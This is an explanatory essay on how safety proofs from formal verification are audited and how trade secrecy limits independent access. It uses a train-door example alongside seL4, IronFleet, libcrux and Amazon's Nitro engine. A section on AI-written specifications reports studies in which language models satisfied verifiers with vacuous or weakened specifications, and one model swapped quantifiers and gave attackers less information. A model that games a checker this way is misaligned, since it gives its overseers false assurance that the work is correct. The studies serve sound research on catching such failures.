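# Confidential source code and the independent audit of safety proofs

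## What is a safety proof, and what does it mean to audit one?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that software does what its makers say it does. Research groups and companies have applied it to operating systems, compilers and, more recently, the software that keeps one cloud customer's data separate from another's. Formal verification of a safety claim produces a safety proof, a mathematical argument that the software meets a stated safety property under stated assumptions. A program has checked each step of the argument.

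A developer can announce such a proof and still keep the source code (the text its programmers wrote), and often the proof itself, as a trade secret. Outsiders are then told that a claim is mathematically certain but can't see all the material behind it. Whether an independent auditor can check the claim depends on what they would have to read and on the terms under which a developer, a court or a legislature will let them read it.

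### Testing and proof

Suppose a small controller must keep a train's doors locked whenever the train's true speed exceeds 1 km/h. Its program starts with the doors locked, unlocks them only on a speed reading of zero, and locks them again at the first reading above zero.

To test this controller, an engineer pulls away from a platform a few hundred times, on a real train or in a simulator, and records when the locks close. Each run covers one pattern of acceleration and one timing of the sensor readings, and the number of possible patterns is unlimited. Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that testing covers a subset of a system's possible states and inputs, perhaps a large one, while a proof covers all the states and inputs of a formal model of the system. Code review and fuzzing (feeding a program masses of random input) have the same limit as testing, as Mulligan, Mure and colleagues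 noted in a talk on the same Amazon software.

The proof for the doors needs four assumptions: the speed sensor is exact, the locks close immediately, a reading arrives every 0.1 seconds, and the train never accelerates faster than 1 m/s². Suppose the doors are unlocked at some moment. The latest reading must have been zero, because any higher reading would have locked them at once. The sensor is exact, so the train was standing still when that reading came in, and at most 0.1 seconds have passed since. In that time the train can have gained at most 0.1 m/s, which is 0.36 km/h. So the doors are never unlocked above 0.36 km/h, and therefore never above 1 km/h.

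That arithmetic covers every way the train can pull away, including ways no tester would think to try, but only for trains that match the assumptions. A train that could accelerate at 3 m/s² might reach 1.08 km/h between two readings, and the argument would then fail even though the program had not changed.

The best-known example of such a proof on real software is for seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may access. The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in its 10,000 lines of verified code since its developers finished the main proof in 2009. Over the same years, they found small defects in every area the proof leaves out: hardware assumptions, compiler assumptions and boot code. A project's report on itself deserves some caution, but the project's page also quotes researchers who spent about six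 years of processor time trying to make CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof, produce wrong code. They failed, though they succeeded with every other compiler they tested.

Nobody in the field thinks a proof makes testing unnecessary. The seL4 developers run hundreds of tests for every code change, some on the unproved parts and some to check whether the behaviour they specified is what they wanted.

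### The parts of a safety proof

Any proof of this kind starts from a specification, a precise statement of what the developer has proved the software does. The specification for the doors is one line: whenever the true speed is above 1 km/h, the doors are locked. A controller that never opened the doors would satisfy it. Industrial specifications are longer. Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine separates the virtual machines of different customers on the same server, and Saidi lists four properties that its proof establishes: nobody without authority can read or change a customer's data; each verified request to the engine has exactly the effect its specification describes; the code never hits a runtime error; and it never misuses memory. The proof covers the requests that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and Amazon calls this coverage a starting point.

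A safety proof also rests on assumptions, which it takes as given. *What the Proofs Assume* lists those for the seL4 kernel in plain language. The proofs assume that the hardware works as the developers' model predicts, that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (for the ARM version) are correct, that about 1,200 lines of boot code have left the machine in a proper starting state, and that no device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel. The developers admit that the proof does not force them to be complete about how the kernel's own use of memory depends on the hardware that protects it: "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions". A list like this lets an outsider check a few specific places where things can still go wrong instead of thousands of lines of code.

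Engineers use a wider term, the trusted computing base, for everything unproved that must work correctly for the property to hold in practice. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of software verification, traces the term to Rushby's 1981 work on computer security. For a train, the trusted computing base includes the speed sensor, the lock motors, the processor, and the tools the developer used to check the proof and build the program.

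The proof concerns a model of the code, because logic applies to mathematical objects and a running program is a physical process. For the doors, the model might contain only a speed, a lock that is open or shut, and a clock that ticks every 0.1 seconds. Larger projects try to keep the model close to the actual source code. According to *Isabelle/HOL*, an article by a member of the Nitro team, the engineers reproduced a significant fragment of the Rust programming language inside their proof software so that they could reason about the Rust code. They also had to describe the Graviton5 processor that the code runs on. These descriptions and the specifications make up much of the formal proof, which is a quarter of a million lines long.

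The proof script is what most people would call "the proof". Adams's 2016 article *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*, still the fullest treatment of this subject, defines it as the series of commands a person uses to guide a theorem prover through the argument. One command can expand into thousands of elementary inferences. Adams's main example is Flyspeck, the project that produced a computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture (no packing of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges). The scripts for its main text run to about 450,000 lines and expand into some 1.3 billion elementary steps, too many for any referee to read.

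Some tools work without a separate proof script. With Gobra, a verifier for the Go language, programmers write conditions into the source code and the tool searches for the proof automatically. The code and most of the proof are in the same files, so a developer cannot easily disclose one and withhold the other.

The proof checker is the program that tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic. Designers try to keep its logical core small, since that is the part that must be correct. Adams counted about 900 lines in the core of HOL Light, the checker behind most of Flyspeck, and more than ten times as many in that of Coq, another widely used system. He points out that virtually every theorem prover has at some time accepted invalid reasoning, and his article includes a script that makes HOL Light accept a false theorem. The seL4 developers, however, consider such errors unlikely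 and say that anyone worried about their proof should worry about its assumptions first.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the seL4 developers are weighing the chance of an honest mistake, whereas Adams wants an auditor to allow for a contributor who cheats. Cheating is a real possibility in a project like Flyspeck, which paid outsiders a bounty for each lemma. Adams's remedy is to export the elementary steps and replay them in a different checker. Checking takes little time for anyone who has the files. Replaying the main text of Flyspeck in one such checker took about six hours, and the Nitro proof ran in half an hour on an ordinary laptop.

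The last item to examine is the compiled program. Trains and servers run a binary, the string of machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code. An auditor therefore needs a source-to-binary link, meaning evidence that the program running in the product came from the code under examination. The CompCert compiler comes with a proof that the assembly code it produces matches the source. For some processors, seL4's developers use an ordinary compiler and then prove that its output is faithful to the source. Saidi says openly that Amazon assumes the Rust compiler is correct. Even CompCert's proof does not rule out all bugs. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) lists the most likely places for bugs in a CompCert-built program, including the unproved code that prints the final assembly text and the compatibility with libraries built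 by other compilers.

All the files behind a safety proof are called verification artefacts. They are the specification, assumptions, model, source code and proof scripts, as well as the tool versions, build records and logs that someone else would need to repeat the work.

### What an audit asks

Adams proposed "proof auditing" because he thought hardly anyone was examining the major computer-checked proofs once they were finished. The proof scripts were free to download, but watching a machine replay them "hardly constitutes a thorough check". He modelled the audit on the engineering safety case, a structured argument, backed by several kinds of evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. When the software is part of a product, an auditor can answer three separate questions.

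To check that the proof is valid, the auditor runs the scripts and confirms that they end in the theorem the developer claims. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) recommends this as the first step for Flyspeck. The auditor also looks for unapproved axioms and for steps that the checker was told to accept without proof. Software can do much of this. Brugger, Keusch and colleagues built a tool, described in *Using Proof Dependencies to Manage Verification Projects* (2026), that traces each proved property back to every assumption it rests on, including assumptions in other parts of the program. They built it because a successful run of a verifier gives little indication of what the developer has achieved.

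The auditor also has to judge whether the proof proves the right thing, by comparing the specification with what people need from the product. In *How to review formalized mathematics* (2013), on the blog Mathematics and Computation, a mathematician who refereed a computer-checked paper wrote that the computer guaranteed that the proofs were correct, but he still had to make sure that the definitions and theorems were correctly formulated. According to *SWE-Proof* (2026), a study of whether language models can repair real software and prove the repairs correct, no program can settle whether a specification matches what people need, because that claim relates a formal object to an informal one. For the train, somebody has to judge whether 1 km/h is a sensible limit and whether passengers must be able to get out after a collision, and a rail engineer is better placed to do that than a logician.

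An auditor must check whether the proof describes the product in use. This question hardly arises in pure mathematics. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reduces the review of its mathematical claims to whether the proof checked and whether the statement is the intended one, but its hardware claims need a further chain of three checkers. For a train, the auditor cannot rely on the files alone and must measure how the sensor and the locks behave, and compare the program installed in the carriage with the one the developer built. Even if the door proof and its specification are correct, the proof does not describe this train if the sensor is slower than the proof assumes. The seL4 developers accept the general point that assumptions about the physical world need checking by means other than proof.

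An independent audit is an examination by people who choose their own methods, reach their own conclusions and do not depend on the developer's approval. Adams replayed and inspected part of Flyspeck, but wrote that this could not count as a proper audit because he had had some involvement in the project. *SWE-Proof* has a similar rule for its software agents, on the ground that whoever wrote a specification has already interpreted the request and is a poor judge of whether the specification matches it.

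### Secrecy and access

A trade secret is information that has value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The definition in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) explicitly includes "programs, or codes", and its wording on technical and engineering information is broad enough to cover proof scripts. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) defines trade secrets in much the same way. Because protection depends on the owner's precautions, a developer who gives files to an outsider will want to set conditions. Access terms are those conditions, written into a court order, a statute or a contract.

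The most familiar version is the protective order, a court order that lets named people inspect confidential material in a lawsuit under set conditions. Reagan (2012) explains in *Confidential Discovery*, a guide for American federal judges, that each side in a civil case can demand relevant information from the other, a process known as discovery. A company that must hand over its secrets can ask the judge to restrict who sees them, but it has to show that disclosure would cause a specific and serious injury. The judge may even let the opposing lawyers read a document that their own client may not. The federal rule, which the Federal Bar Association (2019) quotes, allows an order that a trade secret "be revealed only in a designated way". Such orders can cover source code. In the litigation over unintended acceleration in Toyota cars, the U.S. District Court, Central District of California's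 *Case Protective Order* (2011) governed how the parties exchanged and handled it.

All of this exists only within a lawsuit. Outside court, a safety researcher, or a rail company with questions about its doors, cannot use discovery or ask a judge. The same conditions must come from a contract, which the developer can refuse, or from a statute that obliges it to open the files. A judge can loosen a protective order later, and Reagan notes that courts often let news organisations challenge one, but a contract has no such oversight unless the parties write it in.

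Statutes often provide for regulator-only access, which lets a public authority see the material but not the public or other outside experts. How useful this is depends on who needs the audit. The regulator has to decide whether the train may carry passengers. The rail operator, as the customer, has to run the train, and could measure the sensor delay on its own trains if it had the list of assumptions. Members of the public who ride the train will never replay a proof, so for them an audit consists of whatever the auditor is free to publish. Amazon plans to make the Nitro source code and proofs available to third parties for independent inspection. Saidi's announcement leaves open who those third parties will be and what they may tell everyone else.

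## How can a checked proof still mislead, and which files show it?

A proof can replay without an error even if the train can still run at speed with its doors unlocked. The door proof relies on a speed reading every 0.1 seconds. In that time, a train accelerating at no more than 1 m/s² gains at most 0.36 km/h, well below the 1 km/h limit.

Suppose the manufacturer switches to a cheaper sensor that gives a reading every 0.5 seconds. The train can now gain 0.5 m/s (1.8 km/h) between readings, so the doors can unlock at almost twice the permitted speed. The program and the proof have not changed, and the proof is still valid because its theorem covers only trains whose readings arrive every 0.1 seconds.

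Testing would catch this particular fault. At full acceleration the train reaches 1 km/h after 0.28 seconds, so with the slow sensor any departure that begins within 0.22 seconds after a reading breaks the rule. If drivers pull away at random moments, about 44% of full-power departures will break it.

An engineer with only the specification and the list of assumptions could also find the broken assumption by measuring the sensor, but couldn't tell how much it mattered. A sensor that takes a reading every 0.2 seconds breaks the same assumption, but the train gains only 0.72 km/h between readings, so the property still holds. The engineer would need the source code to work that out, because it shows that the controller locks the doors at the first reading above zero.

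### Wrong and weak specifications

The door specification concerns the train's true speed. Suppose its author had instead written "whenever the latest speed reading is above 1 km/h, the doors are locked". This version is easier to prove because it needs no assumption about the sensor or the acceleration. The developer could then publish a shorter list of assumptions, and the proof would look stronger. But this specification would also hold on the train with the slow sensor, even though that train's doors can be unlocked at 1.8 km/h.

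The best-known evidence that expert teams make such mistakes is *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017). It examined three research systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in which several servers keep copies of the same data. The researchers read the code and specifications, tested the servers with duplicated packets and disk errors, and checked whether a bug in one system also existed in the others.

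The researchers found 16 bugs in the verified systems. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications. In more than eight months, they found none in the protocols that the proofs covered. The issue trackers of four widely used systems without proofs listed 12 protocol bugs from a single year. The researchers warn against comparing bug totals, because the verified systems were prototypes with far fewer features.

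One of the specification bugs was in IronFleet. A network sometimes delivers a request, such as a bank transfer, twice, and the server should carry it out only once. IronFleet's code ensured this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and did not consider the missing requirement part of the property they had proved. Whether the omission was a bug therefore depends on what a reader thought had been proved. The researchers admit that they did not find the omission obvious at first.

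Neither a replay nor a zero-knowledge check, which confirms a result without revealing the files, would expose a weak specification. An auditor can expose one by deliberately breaking the program and seeing whether the proof still goes through. *AxDafny* (2026), which includes 250 programming problems with formal specifications, used this test. In the 234 cases where the test could run, no program altered to return a constant or empty answer passed. However, the auditor needs the source code and the proof, as well as the specification, to run it.

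A specification can also be wrong. Firefox and Linux use HACL*, a library of verified cryptographic code. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, reports that in nine years of use he and his fellow developers twice found errors in the library's specifications and had to change the code and the proofs. He now works at Cryspen on a newer library, libcrux, and wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in its verified code.

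*We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), by the security consultancy Symbolic Software, reports a wrong constant in the specification of ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging secret keys. One step of ML-KEM multiplies a number by 3,329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. The usual way to round is to add half the divisor before dividing and then drop the remainder. The specification instead added 1,664, which is half of 3,329 (rounded down) and the right amount for the reverse operation. With d = 1, the specification turns zero into 832, where the standard gives zero.

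The consultancy is in an open quarrel with Cryspen, but it gives the file and line for each claim. It also says that the running code had the right constant, so Bhargavan's statement could be true of the program even though the specification was wrong. Anyone could have found this error by comparing the specification with the ML-KEM standard, without seeing the running code.

Researchers have also automated part of the search for specification bugs. *DafnyCert* (2026) reports that the tool IronSpec found ten specification bugs in six verified systems written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Each bug let an incorrect program pass verification.

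### Specifications written by AI systems

Much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns language models that write the code, the specification and the proof together. Such a model can satisfy the verifier by writing a specification that requires very little of the program.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced a published method in which a model writes Dafny programs for a verifier to check. On 164 short programming problems, with ten attempts at each, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition (a statement of what the output should be), so the verifier had checked little more than that the program was well formed and would finish. Only 1.9% referred to a definition in the separate specification, but the researchers caution that a programmer can state a meaningful condition without such a reference, so the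 94.7% is the more informative figure. They also give an example of a useless postcondition. A function should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result is not negative, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, went further and tested the meaning of the specifications. They generated 13,716 programs for 762 tasks, using five models and a verifier for Rust. Only 42.3% of the programs that the verifier accepted also completed three checks on the specification without a warning. One model had to specify a function that returns the shortest list in a collection. Its specification required the right length but did not require the list to come from the collection, so given [1, 2] and [3], the function could return [9]. A warning does not always mean the model's specification is wrong,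 because the reference specification it is compared with may be faulty. The researchers reviewed 61 suspicious reference specifications and judged 36 probably defective.

Other samples show similar problems. A manual inspection in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) found that about 9% of the specifications behind successful proofs were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. In mathematics, the model in *Beyond Compilation* (2026) translated 227 informal statements for the proof checker Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations, but only 57.7% met the study's criterion for having the same meaning. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) estimates that about 43% of its proved statements were faithful to the original problem, based on one person's reading of 45 examples. In one of them, the answer to the problem was 129, and the model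 proved only that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129.

*An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes what a human audit of such work involves. Dalal's team at Succinct had a model write Lean proofs for about thirty pages of new cryptography. The proofs needed little human attention because Lean rejects incorrect ones, and writing them exposed an overstated claim in the team's own paper. Most of the effort went into definitions and theorem statements, which can run to a thousand lines for a full protocol.

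The model repeatedly swapped the order of "for every" and "there is". In the train example, "for every train there is a safe sensor interval" is a much weaker claim than "there is a sensor interval that is safe for every train", and a tired reader can miss the difference. The model also gave imaginary attackers less information than real ones would have, which makes a security theorem easier to prove. Dalal now recommends that people write the statements by hand and leave only the proofs to the model.

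In *VEIL*, Dalal, Hemo and colleagues published their statements in English beside the Lean versions, and they say that humans must audit whether the statements match the paper and any implementation. The procedure in *M2F* (2026) also has a human expert compare each statement with its source, because a model reviewing another model's work may share its mistakes.

### Conditions that can never hold

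Suppose the developer of the door controller, worried about slow sensors, adds an assumption that successive readings are at least 0.5 seconds apart but forgets to delete the earlier 0.1-second assumption. No train can meet both conditions, so the theorem no longer covers any trains. The developer could prove the same theorem just as easily for a controller that unlocks the doors while the train is moving at full speed.

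A precondition, which is a requirement on the program's input, can cause the same thing inside a specification. Wang and colleagues point out that if no input can satisfy the precondition, every program meets the specification. They test for this by using the verifier to try to prove that the precondition is always false. If the proof succeeds, the specification is certainly empty. A failed attempt doesn't prove that the specification is sound, so an auditor should also ask for one real example that meets every condition. For the doors, a minute of recorded readings from a working train would be enough.

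### Skipped steps and false axioms

Proof software lets people leave gaps while they work. In Lean, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) notes that a project can compile even though its central theorem depends on a "sorry" through a chain of other results. Tools like the dependency tracer by Brugger and colleagues can find such gaps, but only for someone who has the proof files.

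Build settings can also hide a gap. Part of libcrux unpacks 12-bit numbers. According to Symbolic Software, a lemma in the proof stated that each result fits in a single bit, although 12-bit numbers range from 0 to 4,095. A proof checker would have rejected this false lemma, but the default build setting accepted slow modules such as this one without checking them. The consultancy found no automated run in the repository that changed the setting. Cryspen's status page marked the module as verified for correctness. A similar exemption hid a mismatch between the constants in the ML-KEM code and those in its specification.

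Bhargavan, however, wrote that every change to the repository must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but the files are public, so a reader can check both against the build settings. If Cryspen had kept the files secret, its customers would have had only the status page.

Developers also add axioms for things they cannot prove, such as what a processor instruction does. A false axiom may let a checker accept a false conclusion even when the proof has no missing steps. In *Verification Theatre* (2026), Kobeissi, the researcher behind the libcrux findings, reports an example from that library's digital signature code, where a wrong specification of multiplication undermined the proofs that relied on such axioms.

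### A model that differs from the code or the machine

The door proof treats speed as an exact number. Suppose the real program stores it in whole kilometres per hour and drops the fraction. The controller would then read zero until the train reached 1 km/h, and up to 0.1 seconds more could pass before the next reading, so the doors could stay unlocked until 1.36 km/h. The specification is right and the sensor is as fast as the proof assumes, so nobody would find the fault without comparing the model with the source code.

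Automatic translation reduces this risk, but someone then has to trust the translator. Cryspen writes libcrux in Rust, and a tool called hax translates it into the language of the proof. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) examines hax's 35 translation phases and argues that some distort the program's meaning.

The machine can differ from the model too. *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) gives the example of row-hammer attacks, which corrupt a memory cell without writing to it. Many proofs about software assume that this cannot happen, and the assumption is often unwritten. *DafnyCert* mentions another gap. The CompCert compiler's description of the PowerPC processor did not limit the size of a number stored inside an instruction, so the proof could not rule out numbers too large to fit.

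Murray and van Oorschot discuss a model of ARM processors that is about 7,000 lines long. According to ARM's manual, certain results are "unknown" and may vary from moment to moment, but the model represents them all by one fixed value. Someone could use it to prove that an instruction always returns the same unknown value, though a real chip need not do so. Murray and van Oorschot judged the discrepancy harmless for the isolation property that the model's users had proved, but an auditor would have to make that judgement again for every new property.

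### A faulty checker

Adams worried about errors in the logical core of a proof checker, but the serious tool bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were all outside the core, in software most people would not think to inspect.

IronFleet's developers used a build program, NuBuild, to run the verifier and read its report. NuBuild stopped reading after the line with the number of errors, so it missed a later line that appeared when the prover had crashed. A crashed prover finds no errors, so NuBuild approved the program and built it. The IronFleet download also included incompatible library files that made the prover crash. With both faults present, any program passed, even one containing an obviously false claim. In a separate bug, interrupting the verifier on Linux or macOS produced a message that the files were verified.

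Other teams have found faults in verification tools too. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes how researchers found fifty bugs in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C code, using random test programs. They also found errors in commercial checkers that chip designers use before approving a design, and the makers have since fixed those errors. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents built verified checkers. Reviewers found that a spurious proof had been accepted because of a fault at the point where a checker reports its result, much the same place as the NuBuild bug nine years earlier.

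An auditor can test the developer's tools without seeing the secret proof by giving them a false claim and checking whether they reject it. Replaying the proof in a different checker is a stronger test, but the auditor needs the scripts to do it. The original logs are also useful because they would have contained the missing line about the crash.

### Unverified code at the edges

Eleven of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in connecting code, and nine of those could crash a server or make it hang. Verdi periodically saved a copy of its data to disk, but it erased the old copy before the new one was safely written, so a crash in between lost data. Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate packets. Someone reading Chapar's assumptions could have asked how the servers met this one, but would have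 needed the source code to find out.

An earlier study had found the same weakness in compilers. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) wrote Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. They compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler disagreed with the majority, it was probably wrong. The comparison works only if a program has a single correct result, so Csmith had to avoid 191 kinds of behaviour that the C standard leaves undefined. In three years the team reported more than 325 bugs. Fonseca and colleagues counted 11 of them in CompCert, and Yang and colleagues say that its unproved parts silently produced wrong code. Six years of processor time spent on testing revealed no such errors in the proved parts.

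The record of HACL* extends this history to 2026. Its developers generate 135,000 lines of code from 245,000 lines of verified source, but the library also contains 1,800 lines of unverified C stubs that connect it to different machines. Bhargavan gives no exact count, but he says users found bugs in these stubs more often than the team found errors in the specifications. He introduced a bug of this kind himself in libcrux, in a fallback routine that his test machines never ran. According to GitLab's security advisory, the bug led to incorrect shared secrets and invalid signatures. Nine of the thirteen vulnerabilities that Kobeissi lists in two Cryspen libraries were in unverified code.

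Developers can at least mark which parts a proof doesn't cover. a16z crypto's *Trust boundary and review guide* for its Jolt software labels each piece of evidence as proven, checked or tested, or states that the claim depends on trusting the component. A customer could use such a list to decide which parts to ask about without seeing any code.

### A proof of an earlier version

Suppose drivers complain that a noisy sensor keeps locking the doors at platforms. The developer releases an update that waits for three non-zero readings in a row before it locks them. Three readings take 0.3 seconds, in which the train can reach 1.08 km/h, so the updated controller breaks the rule. The proof on file still replays without error because it covers the old version.

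Bhargavan says that verified code may lose its guarantees when someone changes it, so he wants every change to trigger a new check. An audit report should therefore identify the exact version it covers. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) lists the date of the manuscript, the exact revision of the proof files and the version of Lean.

For a product, the auditor must also check that the installed program came from that version. Auditors usually do this by building the program from the examined source and comparing the result with what customers have, though British assessors of Huawei's telecoms equipment struggled to do so. A developer can make the comparison easier by keeping build records and publishing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes when anyone alters the file.

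### What each level of access would reveal

Fonseca and colleagues' results give only a rough idea of what a reader misses without the code, because the sample is small and the systems were prototypes. Of the 16 bugs they found, 14 were in tools and connecting code. The other two were in specifications, and one of those was in a test program that a developer might not hand over with the main specification.

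In the table, "everything" means all the verification artefacts.

| Failure | What reveals it | Who could find it |
|---|---|---|
| The product breaks an assumption | List of assumptions, compared with measurements of the product | A reader of the specification and assumptions; judging how much it matters may take the source code |
| Wrong specification | Specification, compared with a published standard or with what users need | A reader of the specification alone |
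| Weak specification | Specification; sabotage tests on the source code and proof | A reader of the specification alone, with luck; much more easily a reader of everything |
| Conditions that can never hold | Preconditions and list of assumptions | A reader of the specification and assumptions |
| Skipped steps | Proof scripts, build settings and logs | A reader of everything |
| False axioms | Axioms in the proof files | A reader of the specification and assumptions if the list includes every axiom; otherwise a reader of everything |
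| Model differs from the code | Model and source code side by side, and the translator if there is one | A reader of everything |
| Model differs from the machine | Model, compared with hardware manuals and tests | A reader of everything who can also test the hardware |
| Faulty checker | Tool versions, original logs, and a replay in a different checker | A reader of everything |
| Unverified code at the edges | Source code outside the proof | A reader of everything; a good list of assumptions shows where to look |
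| Proof of an earlier version | Build records, hashes and the installed program | A reader of everything who also has the product |

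## What do companies keep secret about a proof, and why?

An outsider needs all the verification artefacts to find most of these failures, but many companies will not share them all. Glacis, whose software enforces controls on other programs while they run, is unusually open about why. It says that if it published its core code, a rival could clone the engine and build a competing product, with no benefit to customers. Customers must sign a non-disclosure agreement to inspect the source code and what the company calls its machine-checked assurance claim.

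### The case for secrecy

Safety proofs take a lot of work. The developers of seL4 spent about 20 person-years on the proof for fewer than 10,000 lines of code, though some of that time went into libraries that later projects could reuse. Copyright stops a rival from copying the files, but a rival who has read them can write new code to the same design. A patent might prevent that, but the owner has to publish the invention to get one.

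AI systems are weakening this argument, at least for the proof. *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* (Tom's Hardware) describes how a team had AI agents write roughly 6.5 million lines of Lean about the compiled library that encrypts Signal's messages. Most of those lines check the library's machine instructions against a model of the processor. The agents flagged one percent of the codebase for people to review. A rival who can generate a proof this way has less to gain from copying someone else's, though the design of the code may still be worth hiding.

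A rival can also learn from a proof how the program works. To prove a program correct, its developer has to write down why it is correct, mostly as invariants, which are statements that stay true at every step. The door controller needs only one: if the doors are unlocked, the latest reading was zero. A hypervisor, the software that divides one server among several virtual machines, needs a great many, which an engineer with only the source code would have to work out.

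Even a specification reveals something about the design. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* includes one from the Nitro Isolation Engine, covering a request to switch on a virtual processor that is already running. The engine returns an error code and changes nothing else. The formal version is far more complex than that, partly because the engine must first have made several other checks, which are part of the design.

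Disclosure may help attackers too. Fonseca's team found most of its bugs in code that the proofs did not cover, so a list of uncovered functions shows attackers as well as auditors where to look first.

A company that gives up secrecy cannot get it back. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that owners lose their right in a trade secret if they reveal it to people who have no duty to keep it confidential. An owner who shares the secret under a confidentiality agreement keeps the right. The law therefore gives a company no reason to refuse an auditor who signs such an agreement.

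### The case against secrecy

The worry about attackers is least convincing for the code that the proof covers. If the proof and its assumptions hold, someone who reads that code will find no way to break the proved property. They might still find another kind of weakness, such as an operation whose timing reveals a secret, and the unproved code has no such protection. But cryptographers have held since the nineteenth century that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A company that fears readers of its proved code must have some doubt about the proof or its coverage.

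Publication also brings readers the developer would never have chosen. Few companies would invite a review from a critic as hostile as Symbolic Software is to Cryspen.

Publishing files does not guarantee that anyone will read them. Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read parts of a server's memory, was in the public code of the encryption library OpenSSL for two years before researchers reported it in 2014. Adams complained that computer-checked proofs are similarly neglected. A company that keeps its files secret but pays a competent auditor may have them read more closely than one that publishes everything and waits for readers.

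In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), the American law professor Rebecca Wexler criticises secrecy in criminal cases where developers refused to show defendants how the software used against them worked. Trade secret law protects a business from its competitors, and a defendant is not a competitor. If a judge worries that the code might reach a rival, a protective order can deal with that. Wexler concludes that developers do not need a special privilege to withhold the code, and that such a privilege harms defendants by denying them the chance to challenge the evidence.

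Much of this carries over to safety proofs. A rail engineer can inspect a door controller neutrally because he is not going to sell one. A neutral reader for the proof itself is harder to find, because few people have the skill and companies employ many of those who do. An expert who advises one cloud company is an awkward choice to inspect another's secrets. According to *Isabelle/HOL*, the developer of the HOL Light proof checker now works for Amazon. So does a Carnegie Mellon professor who helped create a 200-terabyte proof, the largest ever.

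When a government relies on private software to make decisions, trade secrecy can hide the reasons from the people affected. Sonia Katyal's *The Paradox of Source Code Secrecy* (2019) argues that the law should limit secrecy in such cases. Her argument applies more easily to a door controller on a public railway than to a cloud service whose customers can go elsewhere. Even for the railway it doesn't fit exactly, because Katyal is mainly concerned with civil rights, while passengers want to know that the doors are safe.

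Neither professor denies that some code is a genuine secret. The difficulty is telling which files would reveal a company's technology and which would merely embarrass it. The legal definition of a trade secret helps, because it requires the information to have value that comes from other people not knowing it. One can therefore ask what a rival could build with each file. A clever algorithm clearly qualifies. A build log showing that the checker skipped a module would not help a rival build anything, though it might help the rival win customers.

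A lawyer could plausibly argue that knowledge of the failures in an abandoned design has value, because it saves competitors from repeating them, but this argument is much weaker for a gap in the proof of a product already on sale. By this test, the case for secrecy is strongest for the source code and the invariants, and weakest for the list of assumptions, the list of uncovered functions, the tool versions and the logs. Disclosing the last four would have exposed several of the failures in the previous section, including the crashed prover and the skipped module.

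Some companies publish their specifications, proofs and source code. BlueRock develops NOVA, a hypervisor that competes with closed ones for some uses. According to Help Net Security's *NOVA microhypervisor brings AMD DMA isolation to shared AI infrastructure* (2026), BlueRock keeps its formal specification and proofs on the code-sharing site GitLab and licenses the source code under version 2 of the GNU General Public License. Anyone who distributes a modified version under that licence must offer its source code, which makes it hard for a rival to turn NOVA into a closed product. But the project is still experimental, so it does not yet show that a company can make money this way.

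### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon has published a great deal about its proof of the Nitro Isolation Engine, but not the proof itself. The engine is a small layer beneath Amazon's main hypervisor. The hypervisor still controls which virtual machines to create and when to run them, but it must go through the engine to do anything that touches a customer's data. In December 2025, Mulligan told an academic mailing list that the models and proofs ran to about 260,000 lines (*Nitro Isolation Engine*, 2025). By June 2026, Amazon Science put the figure at 330,000.

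The proof guarantees that every request it covers finishes and has the effect its specification describes. Confidentiality needs a separate theorem, called noninterference. It requires that if two machine states look identical to an observer but contain different private data, they still look identical after any step by the engine. If a program set a public register to 1 only when a private register held a certain value, a state with that value would then look different from a state without it, and the observer could work out something about the private value.

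A real system has to let some information out. In a 2026 conference abstract, Chong, Dockins and colleagues say that their theorem allows for "permitted declassification flows", the information that the engine may reveal. An auditor would want to see a list of these flows early, because each one the developer permits weakens the theorem's guarantee.

It is also hard to tell from outside how much of the engine the proof covers. Mulligan wrote that the engine behaved as specified "for all operations", including abort handling, which is what the engine does when a virtual machine's attempt to use memory or run an instruction fails. Chong and colleagues use the same phrase but then give a shorter list of what they have verified so far:

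- the core requests that manage virtual machines
- power management for virtual machines
- various utility requests
- a subset of abort handling.

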